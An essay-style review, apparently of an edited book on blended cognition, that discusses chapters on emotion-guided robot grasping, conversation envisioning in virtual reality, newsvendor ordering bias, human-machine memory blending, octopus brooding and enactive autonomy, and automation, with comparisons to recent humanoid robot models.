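Ferretti and Chinellato's chapter relies on a distinction that the neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale made famous. One stream of visual processing runs from the back of the brain down towards the temporal lobe and mainly serves recognition, while another runs up to the parietal lobe and mainly guides movement. Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale illustrated the difference in 1995 with a visual illusion in which a disc looks larger because small circles surround it. When people reached to pick up the disc, they opened their fingers to roughly its real size. The separation isn't complete, and the chapter cites many studies of how the two streams interact.

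A robot needs vision for action and vision for recognition to interact. Vision for action can find a surface that fits between two fingers, and the flat of a blade fits well. Vision for recognition can identify the object as a knife. Unless that identification affects the choice of grip, the robot may take hold of the blade.

Danger affects movement in people. Psychologists showed school-age children a hand or a control object, followed by an object that was either safe or dangerous to grasp. The children only had to press one of two keys to classify the second object as natural or man-made. Dangerous objects interfered with their responses, even though danger was irrelevant to the task.

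Ferretti and Chinellato say that existing biologically plausible models of robot grasping don't examine this influence in depth. Chinellato helped to build one of them, a model of the brain areas involved in grasping by sight, which he defined and implemented for his doctoral thesis (Chinellato 2008). The chapter proposes adding findings about emotion to such models. One is that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, helps people change their behaviour when an outcome surprises them. The chapter also cites Lisa Feldman Barrett and Moshe Bar's idea that the brain starts predicting an object's emotional value while it is still recognising the object. If that is right, the value is available early enough to shape the reach.

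The emotional part is a proposal. A version for robots, published later in 2019 by the same researchers and a colleague, takes into account whether an object is dangerous or easily damaged. They also supplied guidelines for building it and a framework for testing it.

An engineer might reply that robots can already avoid knife blades without emotion. Suppose a planner estimates that a grasp has a 95% chance of holding on the blade and 90% on the handle. Based on stability alone, it chooses the blade. If the designer subtracts 20 points for danger, the blade's score falls to 75 and the planner chooses the handle. It isn't obvious that calling the 20 points an emotion adds anything.

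It could add something if the penalty changed with the situation, which is the paper's aim. For example, when a robot passes someone a knife, it should hold the blade so the person can take the handle. The robot also shouldn't simply copy human fear. A blade may not harm a metal hand, so the robot's caution should depend mostly on the people nearby.

Engineers at the Politecnico di Torino have tested a fear-like controller for moving robots, though not for grasping. They named it "low road", after a fast route the brain is thought to use when reacting to threats. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, adjusts the robot's priorities using raw data from its surroundings. A second method, predictive control, plans movements within the task's limits. In a simulation with several kinds of moving hazard, the robot stayed about 3.1 metres away from them, while two conventional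 designs came within 30 and 80 centimetres.

This is better evidence than the rise in simulated spiking that something like fear can improve a robot's decisions, because the engineers measured what the robot did. The robot also needed no artificial dopamine. But keeping three metres away isn't always an improvement, because a robot that had to do so in a hospital corridor might never get past a trolley.

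### Making thoughts visible in a conversation

A robot can hear what people say but often misses why they say it. Maryam Sadat Mirzaei, Qiang Zhang, Stef van der Struijk and Toyoaki Nishida want to help it build common ground, the information that people in a conversation know they share. They propose "conversation envisioning", in which participants and observers go back over a conversation and make their thoughts about it visible. Each explanation then becomes part of the shared information.

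Their chapter uses bargaining as its example. A seller might be willing to accept £40 for a lamp, and a buyer to pay £50. They could agree on any price in between, but neither knows the other's limit. The buyer offers £20, a normal opening bid where she grew up, and the seller takes it as an insult and ends the conversation. The offer is common ground because both of them know what it was, but the seller doesn't know the reason for it.

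A robot that considered only the prices wouldn't understand why the sale failed, or how people play the ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment cited in the chapter. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. People often reject small shares, even though they would gain by accepting. Many of them are angry at being treated unfairly, and a proposer who foresees this anger makes a better offer.

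The method builds on an earlier one called synthetic evidential study, which combines role play, acting by computer characters and group discussion. The authors add virtual reality, so that people can replay a scene and watch it from outside. Mirzaei, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Language learning through conversation envisioning in virtual reality*, tried this with 34 upper-intermediate learners of English, whom they paired across cultures:

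1. The partners sat in separate rooms and received a role-play, such as a negotiation, with secret conditions for each role.
2. They acted it out in virtual reality, while motion capture transferred their gestures to their avatars.
3. A teacher watched and marked moments that needed explaining.
4. Each learner replayed the scene alone and wrote down their thoughts, feelings, reasons and expectations.
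5. The partners exchanged these notes, met for a short discussion and filled in a questionnaire.

In one exchange, a learner asked a direct question out of curiosity, but the partner found it annoying and felt it hurt their pride. Neither knew how the other saw the question until they compared notes.

Mirzaei and colleagues had learners rate the exchange on five-point scales, and most rated it as helpful for finding and clearing up misunderstandings. They also complained that the avatars had no facial expressions, a serious gap in a method for revealing feelings. Every pair followed the same procedure, with no comparison group that just talked afterwards, so the study can't show how much the notes and the virtual reality contributed.

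People did almost all of the envisioning. The platform included an AI agent that could play a role, but only within a limited scope. It took its reactions from real conversations, and people's notes explained those reactions. For a robot designer, the method is therefore mainly useful for collecting examples of what speakers leave unsaid. A robot with a modern language model could now guess that a £20 offer might be customary, and notes from real buyers and sellers would be a good way to check such guesses.

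This chapter cites both Paul Ekman, who argues for a small set of basic emotions, and Barrett, who argues that people construct emotions from learned concepts and their situation. Barrett's view also raises a difficulty for the previous two chapters. If she is right, a cube that assigns anger one fixed combination of chemicals can't be correct, and a robot would have to learn what counts as an insult in a particular market.

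### Robots that work at two speeds

Robot makers have since built systems that combine language, vision and movement. NVIDIA's paper *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model for humanoid robots with two parts named after Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. "System 2" is a vision-language model that interprets the scene and the instruction about 10 times a second. "System 1" turns System 2's output into movements at 120 steps a second. The robotics company Figure announced a similar design, Helix, in February 2025. Its slow part runs at 7 to 9 cycles a second and its fast part at 200. Its 2026 successor, Helix 02, adds an even faster layer for balance and whole-body movement.

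These robots do part of what Vallverdú and Müller ask for. In Helix, the slow part passes its interpretation to the fast part as a set of numbers, and the developers train the two together so that the fast part learns to use the numbers. They give understanding and movement the common form needed to combine different methods. Both parts also receive camera images, so Helix joins vision for recognition to vision for action, much as Ferretti and Chinellato recommend.

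Both parts run all the time, and the slow one always guides the fast one. They don't choose among many ways of reasoning. The editors reject this kind of fixed hierarchy, although what passes through it is flexible.

Neither company describes anything like an emotion in its 2025 system. Engineers trained both systems largely on recordings of robots under human control, so a robot may copy an operator's care with a glass without having any variable for the glass's value. That could be a weakness in new situations. Both systems take in only the instruction, camera images and the position of the robot's body, so neither would detect that a cup of coffee was too hot to hold. A heat sensor would provide that information, but the robot would also need a signal strong enough to interrupt its plan to carry the cup, as pain and fear do in people.

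## What do the chapters on people and animals imply for machine design?

Pain and fear are worth copying in machines because they keep people out of trouble. A designer who wants a robot to reason like a person also has to decide which human habits of thought to leave out because they cause trouble. Four of the book's chapters bear on that decision, although they differ on what blending is and on whether a machine should resemble a person at all.

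### A shortcut that costs money

Kay-Yut Chen and Daniel S. Levine write about decisions on quantity, such as how much stock a shop should buy. These decisions involve both estimating a number and preferring one option to another, which psychologists often study separately.

A standard example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock once, before knowing the demand. In one experiment that Chen and Levine cite, from *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000), 34 business students ordered an imaginary product called a wodget. Each wodget sold for 12 francs, and unsold ones were worthless. The students knew that demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. A wodget cost them 3 francs in 15 rounds and 9 francs in the other 15.

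To find the best order, consider one wodget at a time. At a cost of 3 francs, an extra wodget is worth ordering if the chance of selling it is above 3/12, or 25%. Demand reaches 225 about a quarter of the time, so the seller should stop there. At a cost of 9 francs the chance has to be above 75%, and the best order is only 75. In general, the seller should choose the quantity q for which:

probability that demand is at most q = (price − cost) / (price − value of an unsold item)

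The students ordered too few of the profitable wodgets and too many of the unprofitable ones. A student who orders q wodgets sells about q − q²/600 of them on average, which gives the expected profits in the table.

| | Wodgets cost 3 francs | Wodgets cost 9 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| Students' average order | 176.7 | 134.1 |
| Expected profit from the best order | 1,012.5 francs | 112.5 francs |
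| Expected profit from the students' order | 965.8 francs | 42.7 francs |
| Loss | 46.7 francs (5%) | 69.8 francs (62%) |

(Schweitzer and Cachon's own profit totals are about a third lower, which doesn't fit a price of 12 francs, but their percentages are almost the same, at 5% and 61%.)

Missing the best order by d wodgets costs d²/50 francs, whichever product it is. The two mistakes are therefore similar in size, but the second looks much worse because there was less profit to lose. A student who ordered the average demand of 150 would have lost all the expected profit on the 9-franc wodgets.

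Practice didn't help, as average orders hardly changed from round to round. In a second experiment, all 44 students had studied the newsvendor problem the year before, and they made the same mistakes. Some of them faced demand of between 901 and 1,200 and couldn't lose money whatever they ordered, so the mistakes can't be explained by people treating losses differently from gains. Schweitzer and Cachon were left with two explanations. Either people start from average demand and adjust too little, or they dislike finding out that they ordered the wrong amount and stay near the middle to keep that error small.

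The result is well supported. Davis and Flicker (2023), in *Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”*, repeated the first experiment with 40 students at each of two universities. The average orders were 196 and 131 at one, and 178 and 134.5 at the other. They also cite earlier findings that professional purchasing managers made the same mistakes and that 100 rounds of practice didn't remove them.

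Chen and Levine explain shortcuts of this kind with research on memory and with neural networks that model the functions of particular brain regions. One theory they cite, fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people remember the gist of information as well as its exact details, and often decide by the gist. A shopkeeper's gist might be "we usually sell about 150", which would pull every order towards the middle regardless of cost.

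A neural network that reproduced this pull would model a shopkeeper well, and a supplier's robot could use it to predict that shops will order too little of a high-margin product. But the network would run the shop badly, so the book's publicity is wrong to celebrate "bad reasoning" in this case. A robot that knows the costs and the demand should use the formula. Schweitzer and Cachon describe a fashion company where an algorithm based on the newsvendor problem raised profits by about 60% over the managers' unaided decisions.

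Ordering more than the formula gives could still be sensible if running out does harm, but a designer can add that harm to the formula instead of copying the shortcut. Suppose the 9-franc wodgets were medicines, and each unmet request did 24 francs' worth of harm. Ordering one too few would cost 27 francs (3 in lost profit and 24 in harm), and ordering one too many would cost 9. The best order would be 27/36, or 75%, of the way up the range of demand, which is 225 wodgets instead of 75.

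Schweitzer and Cachon suggest having managers forecast demand and a computer turn the forecast into an order. They warn that managers might then distort their forecasts to get the orders they want.

### Joining two memories

Robert Earl Patterson and Robert G. Eggleston propose joining a person's cognition to an autonomous machine's. They call this "blending", a word Vallverdú and Müller use for a mixture of methods within one agent. Patterson and Eggleston think researchers working on human-machine teams have an incomplete view of human cognition. They consider meaning making, or working out what a situation signifies, the most important part of human cognition because animals depend on it for survival.

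In *A comparison of synthesis and integrative approaches for meaning making*, Eggleston and Fenstermacher (2017) present a theory of meaning making that involves pattern synthesis and memory recombination. They contrast synthesis with the usual way of combining sensor data, in which a system has a ready-made "container" for each class of object and fills it with attributes. For a trawler, these might be its length, speed and heading. If the trawler stops above an undersea cable at night, the attributes can be complete and correct without showing whether the crew is fishing, mending an engine or cutting the cable. To judge that, an observer has to consider the stop alongside the weather, the boat's owner and the week's news. Eggleston and Fenstermacher would keep the containers for detecting and tracking objects, and use synthesis to understand the situation.

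People can imagine events they have never seen by combining parts of different memories. A coastguard officer can imagine a trawler cutting a cable this way. Patterson and Eggleston cite Demis Hassabis and colleagues, who found in 2007 that patients with amnesia from hippocampal damage struggled to imagine new experiences as well as to remember old ones.

If understanding depends on which memories come together, changing the memories will change the understanding. Patterson and Eggleston therefore propose to blend human and machine cognition by manipulating the memories of both while they make meaning. For instance, a machine might show the officer the track of a boat that behaved the same way last year, and the officer might tell the machine to ignore records from the fishing season.

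The officer and the machine may stop catching each other's mistakes. Suppose each misses one threat in ten. If their mistakes are independent and either can raise the alarm, together they miss one in a hundred. If the machine has chosen what the officer remembers, they will tend to miss the same threats, and the figure could be close to one in ten.

Teams of people and AI also have a mixed record. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that they tend to do worse than AI alone on judgments and decisions, but gain from working together when they create content or formulate problems. It recommends making AI part of the person's own thinking, which is close to what Patterson and Eggleston want. Working out what a trawler is doing is partly a matter of formulating the problem, so blending is more likely to help there than in ordering stock.

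Patterson, who works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, has since applied similar ideas to machines that have to understand a situation themselves. *Sensemaking in Novel Environments* (Patterson, Buccello-Stout and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an artificial agent to make sense of unfamiliar surroundings. The method uses signs, which stand for something else as smoke stands for fire, and frames, which are bodies of knowledge about familiar kinds of situation. The agent's memories are "content-addressable", meaning that part of a memory is enough to retrieve the rest. Memories that share attributes interact, and their combined response represents a new object, event or situation. That response serves as a sign of what is likely to happen.

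A rescue robot might enter a flooded cellar for the first time. The brown water matches its memories of rivers, where water hides the bottom, and the walls match its memories of dry cellars, some of which had a pit in the floor. From these memories together, the robot infers that it could fall into a hidden pit, although it has never come across one.

This is a better example of blending than the editors' cup of coffee, because the result contains something that neither memory had. But the brown surface also matches the robot's memories of gravy and polished tables. The agent now has to select among memories instead of methods, and it needs a way to favour the combinations that matter. Patterson and colleagues offer their findings as suggestions, so the next step would be to test how often an agent's synthesized signs are right. A fair test would include a modern vision-language model, which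 can often recognise hazards in an unfamiliar scene without explicit frames.

### The octopus that stopped eating

Corentin Chanet and David Eubelen study animals to find out what would make a machine autonomous. They oppose an enactive account of autonomy. Enactive theorists hold that an organism creates a meaningful world by acting in it, rather than building an internal picture of a ready-made one. As *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) summarises the view, autonomous systems regulate their relations with their surroundings in ways that keep them viable.

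The usual example is a living cell. The cell makes a membrane, the membrane keeps certain chemicals in, and the chemicals make more membrane. Enactive theorists call this kind of loop organisational closure. It gives the cell a standard of good and bad that no designer supplied. Sugar is good because it keeps the loop going, and poison is bad because it breaks the loop. For an agent with a mental life, Xabier Barandiaran states the standard as a command: "behave so as to sustain your capacity to behave".

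Most robots don't sustain themselves in this sense. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo distinguish behavioural autonomy (how independently an agent acts) from constitutive autonomy (whether it produces and maintains itself). A delivery robot that finds its own charger has some behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy, because people made its battery and will have to replace it.

Chanet and Eubelen reply that autonomy isn't the same as self-maintenance or organisational closure and can even violate them. They argue this from four real-life cases, including a brooding octopus. Their references also cover black lemurs that rub millipedes on their bodies, horses that injure themselves, rhesus monkeys that persistently prefer risky options, tree crickets that make their own sound baffles, and spiders that build webs, so the other three cases probably come from these.

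The octopus was a female *Graneledone boreopacifica* that Bruce Robison and colleagues found in 2007, guarding her eggs on a rock about 1,400 metres down, off the coast of California. They visited the site 18 times over 53 months. She was on the eggs each time, and they never saw her eat, even when crabs and shrimps came close. She shrank, her skin turned pale and her eyes became cloudy. She was still there in September 2011, but a month later she had gone, and the empty egg capsules showed that the young had hatched. Octopus mothers normally die when brooding ends. No other known animal broods its eggs for so long.

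If good and bad depended only on keeping herself going, she should have left the eggs and eaten a crab. An obvious objection is that her genes made her stay, so her behaviour reveals nothing about autonomy. Chanet and Eubelen give two replies:

- If her genes did set the standard, it came from the history of her species. The enactive account would still be wrong to derive every standard from the organism's own closure.
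- Genes rarely correspond one-to-one with complex behaviour. Biologists who explain behaviour as an optimal strategy for reproduction often misunderstand the concepts and lack data.

The first reply is evidence against the enactive account, but it doesn't show that the octopus is autonomous, because a parcel robot that runs its battery flat to finish a delivery also neglects its own maintenance while only following instructions. The second reply is weaker, because animals can inherit a behaviour that depends on many genes. There is also evidence that the mechanism is fairly simple. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands of brooding females of another octopus species, and they left their eggs, began to feed again and lived much longer. The gland may not be the whole explanation of the behaviour, but Wodinsky's result makes it harder to argue that the mother's sacrifice follows a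 standard of her own.

Some enactive theorists also defend their view by applying self-maintenance to habits as well as bodies. Brooding could then be a pattern that keeps itself going even while it destroys the animal. Ezequiel Di Paolo writes that habits "are never bad for themselves". Chanet and Eubelen ask how this can account for disgust or boredom with one's own behaviour. Their question is a good one, because someone who gives up a habit out of boredom is judging it by a standard that didn't come from the habit.

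Chanet and Eubelen propose starting from activities instead of individuals. In their model, the processes that establish an agent's standards are "distributed across an intricacy of milieus". For example, when prey become faster, a speed that used to be good enough for their predator no longer is, and a faster predator changes what is good enough for the prey. Neither animal's standards come from its body alone. Chanet and Eubelen also point out that animals can't avoid leaving traces, such as scent, which other animals use.

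An artificial agent would therefore have to help establish its own standards by interacting with others. Recharging on time or having an input labelled "thirst" wouldn't be enough. Chanet and Eubelen quote Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke's objection that the desires of a robot with such an input are metaphorical at best.

Their most practical suggestion is to give simulated robots that develop preferences a function borrowed from developmental robotics, which makes a stable environment "get boring" over time. The robot's preferences would then change from internal causes. A programmer could build this, although the designer would still decide how fast boredom sets in. The rest of the model is harder to program, a difficulty that *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* also finds in many enactive approaches.

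A hospital wouldn't want a robot that grew bored with delivering blood samples. Chanet and Eubelen partly accept this. They distinguish robotics as a science from robotics for practical purposes, and the kind of autonomy they describe belongs mainly to the science.

### Automatic people

In *Blended Automation*, Vassilis Galanos (2019) questions whether people and machines are as different as the phrase "human-like machine" implies. The chapter compares how psychoanalysts, psychologists and engineers use the related words "automation", "automatism", "automaton" and "autism". People tend to link human consciousness with non-automatic behaviour, and the unconscious with automatic behaviour, such as driving home without remembering the route. They see machines as wholly automatic and unconscious. But if people act automatically for much of the day, automatic behaviour can't distinguish them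 from machines.

Galanos therefore treats both as "inforgs", or informational organisms, and sorts their behaviour into four boxes, the last of which is unknown.

| | Not automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Human | (a) conscious | (b) unconscious |
| Machine | (d) X | (c) "conscious" |

Galanos then borrows cross-multiplication from algebra, so that X = (a × c)/b. For example, if 6 is to 3 as X is to 4, then X is 8. Here the formula stands for a research programme in which researchers would study how conscious people deal with unconscious machines every day, then analyse the results using topics from the study of unconscious human behaviour. This should clarify X, which Galanos describes as what people really fear when a machine behaves erratically and they mistake it for conscious.

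The algebra is only an analogy, and it assumes what is in doubt, that the two kinds of behaviour are related in machines as they are in people. The remark about fear is more useful. A robot that hesitates, changes its mind or handles the same task differently the next day seems more human, but it may alarm the people around it. Blended cognition would encourage this behaviour, since the editors want no fixed hierarchy of control.

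Making a robot "human-like" can therefore mean copying what people do automatically, such as tightening their grip on a slipping cup, or copying their flexibility. The first makes the robot more dependable, but the second makes it harder to predict. A designer who wants both could have the robot announce a change of plan before acting on it.

### When is a person the right model?

The chapters differ on what is to be blended. For Chen and Levine, it is estimation and preference in one person's choice. Patterson and Eggleston want to blend a person's memory with a machine's. Chanet and Eubelen think an agent's activity is already mixed with its surroundings, and Galanos blends the categories of human and machine.

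The chapters also disagree about humans as a model. Patterson and Eggleston admire how human memory uses gist to make sense of new situations, but this reliance on gist may also pull a shopkeeper's order towards the middle. A robot that copied human memory closely could inherit both the strength and the bias. It would be safer to keep the formula for ordering stock as a separate tool, as Wang does with specialised techniques around his single logic.

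Patterson and Eggleston also value meaning making because it helps animals survive, but the octopus apparently found something more important than her own survival. A robot near patients should sometimes put their safety before its own, for example by letting a runaway trolley hit it instead of them. Its designer can write that priority into the controller without first making the robot autonomous.

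*Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes human thinking about causes as adapted to the conditions in which people live, which suggests copying people when a machine will work in similar conditions. People can act on things and watch the result, which makes causes much easier to learn than passive observation does. They also live among others, whose actions they can copy and whose intentions they can guess. A household robot shares these conditions, so human habits are a reasonable starting point for it, though it may not need all of them. Some machines learn useful behaviour by trial and reward without an explicit model of the world. A program that orders stock from sales records has known costs and plenty of time to calculate, so it needs human habits only to predict what its customers and suppliers will do.
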